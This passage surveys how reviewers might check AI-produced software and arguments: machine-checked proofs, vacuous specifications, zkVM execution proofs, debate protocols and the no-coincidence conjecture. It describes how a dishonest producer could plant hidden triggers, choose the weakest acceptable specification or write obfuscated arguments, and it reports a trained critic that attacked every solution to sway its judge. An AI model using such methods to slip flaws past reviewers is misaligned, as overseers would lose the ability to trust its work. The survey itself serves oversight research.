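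Finally, a proof can rest on stated assumptions. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports a proof about part of Binder, a component that passes messages between programs. Whatever bytes a user's program sends, this part returns either a valid object or an error code and never crashes. The proof assumes one fact about how much memory certain types of data occupy. A stated assumption like this is easier to find and examine than those built into the model of the hardware, such as the assumption that memory never flips a bit.

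### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few software producers could have met a demand for proofs. The best-known verified program, an operating system kernel called seL4, has under 10,000 lines of C code. Researchers finished its proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work on the proof and the tools for it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that, in a collaboration with Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. In each test, a small program passes the input to the library. The team turned the tests into formal statements about the compiled programs, Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took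 a few weeks.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Because the proofs cover all of these inputs, of which there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million, they rule out even a planted memory error with a 128-bit trigger. The guarantee holds in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. Most computers and phones have x86 or ARM processors, so the proofs do not cover the compiled files that most people run.

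The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs for some entry points therefore cover repaired code, and Claude found no proof for others.

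A guarantee against crashes does not rule out the planted line in the access routine. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such flaws logic bugs, in which the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, but rarely in a way that automated tools detect. But developers can make some of these rules explicit. If the test program for the access routine ran admit(x) and asserted that the answer matched the staff list, a proof that no assertion ever fails would rule out the planted line.

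In a few cases, Claude also proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET describes a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of how the standard interpreter, CPython, behaves. Nobody can prove that such a description is accurate, so the team compared the new interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two interpreters agreed on 99.95 percent of them, and the differences were known edge cases.

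A Google team went further in specifying what the software is for. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the main code library of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages, as compiled for ARM processors. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents searched for proofs. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it against the approved specification. The results cover properties such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages.

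The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. At 400 lines an hour, a person could read the 26,000 lines in 65 hours, while reading the proofs would take about eight working years. Anyone who planted hidden behavior in the library would have to get it past the people reading the specifications and processor model.

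Other projects work from source code. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a pipeline for Rust cryptographic libraries. Two tools, hax and Aeneas, translate the production code into Lean. Engineers then connect the translated code to libraries of formal mathematical specifications and prove that it matches them. Anyone relying on the proof has to trust the translation as well as the Rust compiler.

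The remaining human work is mostly in writing the definitions and theorem statements, which a kernel cannot check. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when the company used Claude to verify its own cryptographic protocols, this work was harder than the proofs, which needed little human involvement because a wrong proof fails to check. The effort exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics, where a protocol had a slightly weaker privacy property than the company had claimed.

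### Programs that pass without proving much

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how little that label can mean when AI writes the code, the specification and the proof.

They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can attach "ensures" clauses to a routine to state what must be true of its result, and the verifier tries to prove them. Without these clauses, the verifier still checks that the routine eventually stops and doesn't misuse its data, but not that its answer is right.

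For the first experiment, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another team's method, which writes programs in Dafny and converts them to Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of short programming exercises. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs.

| Exercises | Programs | Accepted by the verifier | Any ensures clause | Clause tied to a separate specification |
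|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

A clause counts as tied if it mentions a function or condition defined in the specification file that accompanies the program. The low figures probably have a lot to do with the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original team. The prompt's example has no ensures clause and lists expected answers as run-time tests, which Dafny's verifier assumes to be true. Most of the programs worked (92.6 percent of those for HumanEval passed its basic tests), but the verifier's approval wasn't evidence that they did.

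The 1.9 percent figure comes from a check that, as Vempaty and colleagues stress, looks only at names. A clause requiring the result to equal twice the input is meaningful but fails if it mentions nothing from the specification file, while a clause naming a condition that is always true passes. The absence of any clause is stronger evidence. About 95 percent of the accepted HumanEval programs had none, so the verifier had proved no general statement about their results.

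The second experiment used the researchers' own system, which rejects programs without a tied clause, and produced programs in Rust. Some of the fully verified programs still failed tests that were withheld from the system: 124 of 1,080 on one collection (11.5 percent) and 229 of 1,545 on another (14.8 percent). A weak specification can cause this. For example, if a routine should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of at least zero, a routine that always returns 0 satisfies the specification.

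Besides weak specifications, the conversion from Dafny to Rust or the tests themselves could have caused some of the failures. Vempaty and colleagues did not work out how many failures each cause explains, and they tested one model. The two experiments used different systems and languages, so multiplying their percentages together would be meaningless.

Of 1,316 programs in the second collection that were verified and passed every test, only 535 also passed a set of checks that includes whether the specification rejects known wrong answers. A program can therefore be correct while its specification is too weak to rule out a tampered replacement. The model in these experiments had no reason to hide anything, but a dishonest producer would choose the weakest specification that the reviewer would accept.

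Reviewers can test a specification by tampering with the program. If the proof for the access routine still succeeds after they add the planted line, the specification is too weak. Reviewers should also search for places where the producer has switched the verifier off. Dafny lets a programmer mark a statement as true without proof, and one false assumption can make everything else provable.

### Proofs that a program ran correctly

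Cryptographers also use "proof" for evidence about a single run of a program. Suppose a company runs a program on its own computers and sends a customer the answer. A proof of correct execution lets the customer check that the program gives this answer on this input, with far less work than running it again. Systems that produce such proofs for ordinary programs are called zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, because they can also keep some of the data secret.

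The company's software records the state of the machine after each step in a large table and encodes the table as polynomials. If every step follows the machine's rules, the polynomials satisfy certain equations. The customer's software tests these equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so if d is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, the probability that a false equation passes one test is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

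These proofs prevent the company from secretly running a different program from the one the reviewer approved, but they don't show whether anything was planted in that program. The tampered access routine returns YES when someone runs it on the secret string, and the company can produce a valid proof that it did.

The proof system is itself software, and mistakes in it can be serious. Runtime Verification warns that a bug in one step of the procedure that tests the polynomials would silently invalidate every proof a zkVM produces. In October 2025, Succinct and Nethermind announced a joint effort to verify all the core "chips" of a zkVM called SP1 Hypercube. These chips are the sets of equations that check each kind of machine instruction. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in that system and explains that the verification established strong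 security properties for certain parts of it.

A company whose access routine is a trade secret could, in principle, combine execution proofs with formal ones. It would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the routine but not the code. Then it would run a proof checker inside a zkVM and publish evidence that the checker had accepted a formal proof for the routine with that fingerprint. Each login decision would come with a proof that the same routine had made it. If the zkVM and the proof checker are sound, customers would know that the routine meets its specification without seeing its code. They would still have to read the specification and decide whether it rules out everything that worries them, including how long the routine takes to answer.

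## Flaws hidden in long arguments, and explanations weaker than proof

AI systems also produce research findings, engineering designs and policy analyses, and nobody can write a formal specification for most of these. Reviewers have to judge ordinary-language arguments that may be too long for one person to check.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to find flaws hidden in long arguments. One AI defends a claim, another attacks it, and a human judges only the narrow point on which they finally disagree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a large code change. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The code's author defends the function by citing a library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version of the library is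 different from the documented one. The judge can settle this by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the code.

Debate of this kind works only if the critic can find the flaw. A critic with unlimited computing time could always find it, but real critics have limited computing time.

### A flaw that neither side can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in experiments with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

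Suppose an AI submits a safety analysis whose conclusion depends on all of its 1,000 steps, and one step is wrong. A judge who checks 30 steps at random has a 3 percent chance of finding the error. A critic can narrow the search by repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining argument to dispute, reaching a single step after about ten choices. But a critic who has no idea where the error is will make every choice correctly only about one time in 1,000.

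Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are right, and a dishonest critic says that each has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If errors were independent, the whole argument would hold with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the critic's doubts sound reasonable. The judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases: a long argument, a critic who cannot point to an error, and a sample of steps that look fine. Even checking every step might not settle whether the argument is right, because a judge who wrongly doubts one sound step in 100 would doubt about ten of these.

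Barnes and Christiano describe a simple way to build a long argument with hidden flaws. The arguer picks a substantial subclaim that is probably true if the answer being defended is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. They then argue that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, and repeat this with other subclaims. If the answer is wrong, ten rounds produce about five false claims, which is enough for a convincing case, and the arguer doesn't need to know which claims are false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

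Another example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no published method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a critic who could reliably tell which one to dispute, round after round, could factor the number.

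A judge might reject this particular argument because finding factors is much harder than checking the primality test. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how its author reached the conclusion, but neither does the argument that an expert who relies on intuition has to construct for a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step.

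### How this compares with a planted trigger

The factoring argument closely resembles the planted line that uses a one-way function. The reviewer has good reason to believe that something is wrong, but finding it would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

An argument could contain a version of the live-or-dead branch. Suppose one step states that the constant h is not an output of the pseudorandom generator G. The step is almost certainly true if the author drew h at random and false if the author computed h by running G on a secret seed, but no efficient reader can tell which happened. A reviewer can still ask why the argument needs this step and reject it, as they would reject an unexplained constant in code.

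Most arguments contain nothing like this, and the comparison is only an analogy for them. The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) covers only programs that compute the same function, and an argument in ordinary language does not compute a function. No known procedure turns a flawed argument into one that is provably indistinguishable from a sound one. Barnes and Christiano could not see how to tell flawed arguments from sound ones, but a better reviewer might be able to.

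Someone who plants a trigger has to know it to use it, but the author of an obfuscated argument may not know about the error. An honest author can write such an argument by accident, and mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. Planted behavior also appears only when triggered, whereas a false conclusion is false from the start, so a reviewer can sometimes show that it is false by another method, as with the primality test, without finding the bad step.

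### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the author's ignorance against the author. In their protocol, prover-estimator debate, the critic only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The author, called the prover, gains by showing that the critic, called the estimator, got these probabilities wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim under debate is true. The prover receives a small reward that is larger the more the two agree.
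2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and the judge's software works out whether the current claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the predicted direction and loses if it differs in the other direction.
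5. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise each round. Suppose the estimator assigned a claim a probability of 90 percent, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60 percent. A prover who said the 90 percent was too high gains 0.3 on average, before scaling for the round.

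Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can assign probabilities under which exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. The main claim then has no chance of being true, but each subclaim has a 90 percent chance. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so a prover who cannot find the flaw gains very little.

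A dishonest estimator can assign a 90% probability to each of ten true subclaims. The main claim then looks false, although each estimate is off by only 10 points, and the honest prover gains little by exposing such small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for honest provers whose arguments are stable.

A step is ρ-stable if, for every ε, randomly changing the correct answers to its subclaims so that each is wrong with probability at most ε changes the verdict on the main claim with probability at most ρε. The changes may depend on one another. If the main claim requires ten subclaims to be true, and all ten are, making one of them false at random gives ε = 0.1 and always changes the verdict, so ρ is 10. If a claim instead requires support from most of five studies, and four support it, changing the verdict means overturning at least two of the four, so ρ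 is only 2.

For a debate of depth d, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average payoff to

p/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where p is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. Training a prover to maximize its payoff should therefore favor correct answers. The upper limit does not require stability, so the protocol may reject a true claim that has no stable argument, but it does not reward false ones on average.

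Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but their bound allows far more. Ignoring constant factors, the estimator may need q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² calls to the prover's model, where q is the number of subclaims per step and n is the length of the question in bits. With q = 5, ρ = 2 and d = 6, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/128, so η must be well below that. If η is a tenth of that, the bound is about 10¹³ calls per bit of the question. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly comparing its answers with the truth, which isn't practical, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

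The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors.

### Arguments that depend on every step

In a discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but said the protocol does not solve the examples that first revealed the problem. The stability condition excludes arguments in which every step must be right, including mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debating only the other subclaims. That would not help with a long chain of informal reasoning.

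Irving added that the estimator must have the prover's knowledge. A stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator cannot answer. This matters a great deal when the producer is more capable than the reviewer.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover states which subclaims are true, and loses at once if the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Suppose a prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when in fact most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must be false, so a critic who knows nothing about the papers can pick one at random and expose a lie at least about 26 percent of the time.

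The critic catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, and at least 1/ρ^d over a debate of d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the critic succeeds in at least one debate in 1,024 on average, so about 3,070 debates give a 95 percent chance of exposing a false answer. By comparison, a five-step argument with 99 subclaims per step would contain about 9.5 billion final claims. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average across questions, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

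Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. Even a checker that sees the entire argument and has an honest assistant needs on the order of ρ^d judgments if the final claims are all different. If the checker asks for far fewer, there is some set of final claims that it will probably miss and whose answers could reverse the conclusion. For an argument that splits every claim into two necessary parts through twenty levels, ρ^d is about a million. The argument also has about a million final claims, so debate takes almost as many judgments as checking every one.

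This is the closest known result to a theorem that arguments can hide flaws. It is more like the limit on testing a program for a 128-bit trigger than like iO, because it treats human judgment as a black box.

### Training models to debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debated reading-comprehension questions, and stronger models judged the final claims. Neither side learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the corresponding prover's average reward was mostly negative. Subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

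Guan and Hou attribute their results to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way gradient-based training works. Their evidence does not show whether this mismatch or the weakness of the models was responsible. The debates were shallow, the smallest prover barely changed during training, and none of the tests included a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou say the results do not refute the protocol.

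Training with a simpler protocol has gone better but revealed another problem. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, one model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another criticized them, and a third judged them. The solutions became more accurate over training, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. That critic gains only by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, whereas an estimator loses if the prover shows that it gave a true claim too low a probability.

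### The no-coincidence conjecture

Sometimes nobody can prove a claim about a program, but a reviewer still wants a good reason to believe it. Mathematicians often have such reasons. For example, they believe without a proof that every digit appears equally often in π. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains this with the informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

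In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit preserves information, so the output determines the input. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an efficient algorithm V that reads C and a string of advice, such that:

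- for every C that has property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

Property P would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a circuit without special structure. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled all its inputs at random, each of these would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly e^(−1024), or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has the property because the final zeros all become ones. The conjecture is, in effect, that every circuit with the property has some structure that can be described in short advice.

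Testing cannot establish property P for large n. When n is 128, a typical random circuit has about 2¹²⁸ inputs that violate it, but they are so sparse that a tester needs about 2¹²⁸ tries to find one.

Proving that a circuit has property P can also be hard. Any circuit D with n input bits can be turned into a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged when D outputs 1 and flips them when D outputs 0. The new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. So if D outputs 1 whenever the access routine admits a string that is not on the staff list, property P means that the routine is clean. If the conjecture required V to reject every circuit without the property, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt.

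The conjecture lets V accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as they are rare among random circuits. V only has to detect structure that could produce the property. An honest producer without a proof could then supply an explanation that a reviewer could check efficiently. The explanation would be weaker than a proof but could cover rare inputs that testing would miss.

It would offer much less protection against a dishonest producer, who does not choose circuits at random. V must accept every routine with a dead branch, because those routines are clean. The natural explanation for why a branch is dead is that G reaches almost none of the possible values of h, but this is also true when the branch is live. If V rejected every live version, the advice it accepts for a dead branch would be a short proof that the branch is dead. So if some dead branches have no such proof, V must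 accept some live ones.

The Alignment Research Center is mainly interested in trained neural networks, which fit their training data far better than random networks do. It hopes that software can use explanations of this fit to flag inputs that a network handles unusually and to estimate the risk of rare failures. Humans may not be able to understand these explanations.

### Evidence on the conjecture

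The main argument for the conjecture is the intuition behind Gowers's principle. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Center, also reports that in experiments on small reversible circuits with property P, the circuits' structure made it obvious why they had the property. This is weak evidence about large circuits, whose structure could be much harder to describe.

Obfuscation alone does not provide a counterexample. If a producer obfuscates a circuit that has a short explanation, the advice can be the original circuit, its explanation and the random choices the obfuscator made. V can then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same obfuscated circuit.

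Many theoretical computer scientists nevertheless think the conjecture is false. One objection is that some mathematical facts may have no explanation shorter than checking every case, and the fact that a particular circuit has property P might be one of them. Refuting the conjecture by exhibiting such circuits would be hard, because a proof that a whole family of them has the property could itself serve as advice. But Neyman points out that someone could show that every V fails on some circuit without identifying which one.

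The Center thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This gives critics more ways to challenge the conjecture, although refuting a stronger version would show only that either the conjecture or the assumption is false.

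There are arguments about the conjecture, but no one has yet proved or refuted it. The Alignment Research Center formulated it in 2023 and had stopped working on it directly by the time it published the conjecture. The Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that its research turned in 2025 to the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs from its internal structure than random sampling would reveal. *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this goal, the matching sampling principle, which holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

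A method that only matches random sampling would not reveal a 128-bit trigger, so a reviewer would need one that does far better on extremely rare inputs. In the Center's earlier work on estimating the probability of rare outputs, methods that used a model's internals beat naive sampling, but nobody has shown that such methods can detect a trigger hidden with cryptography.
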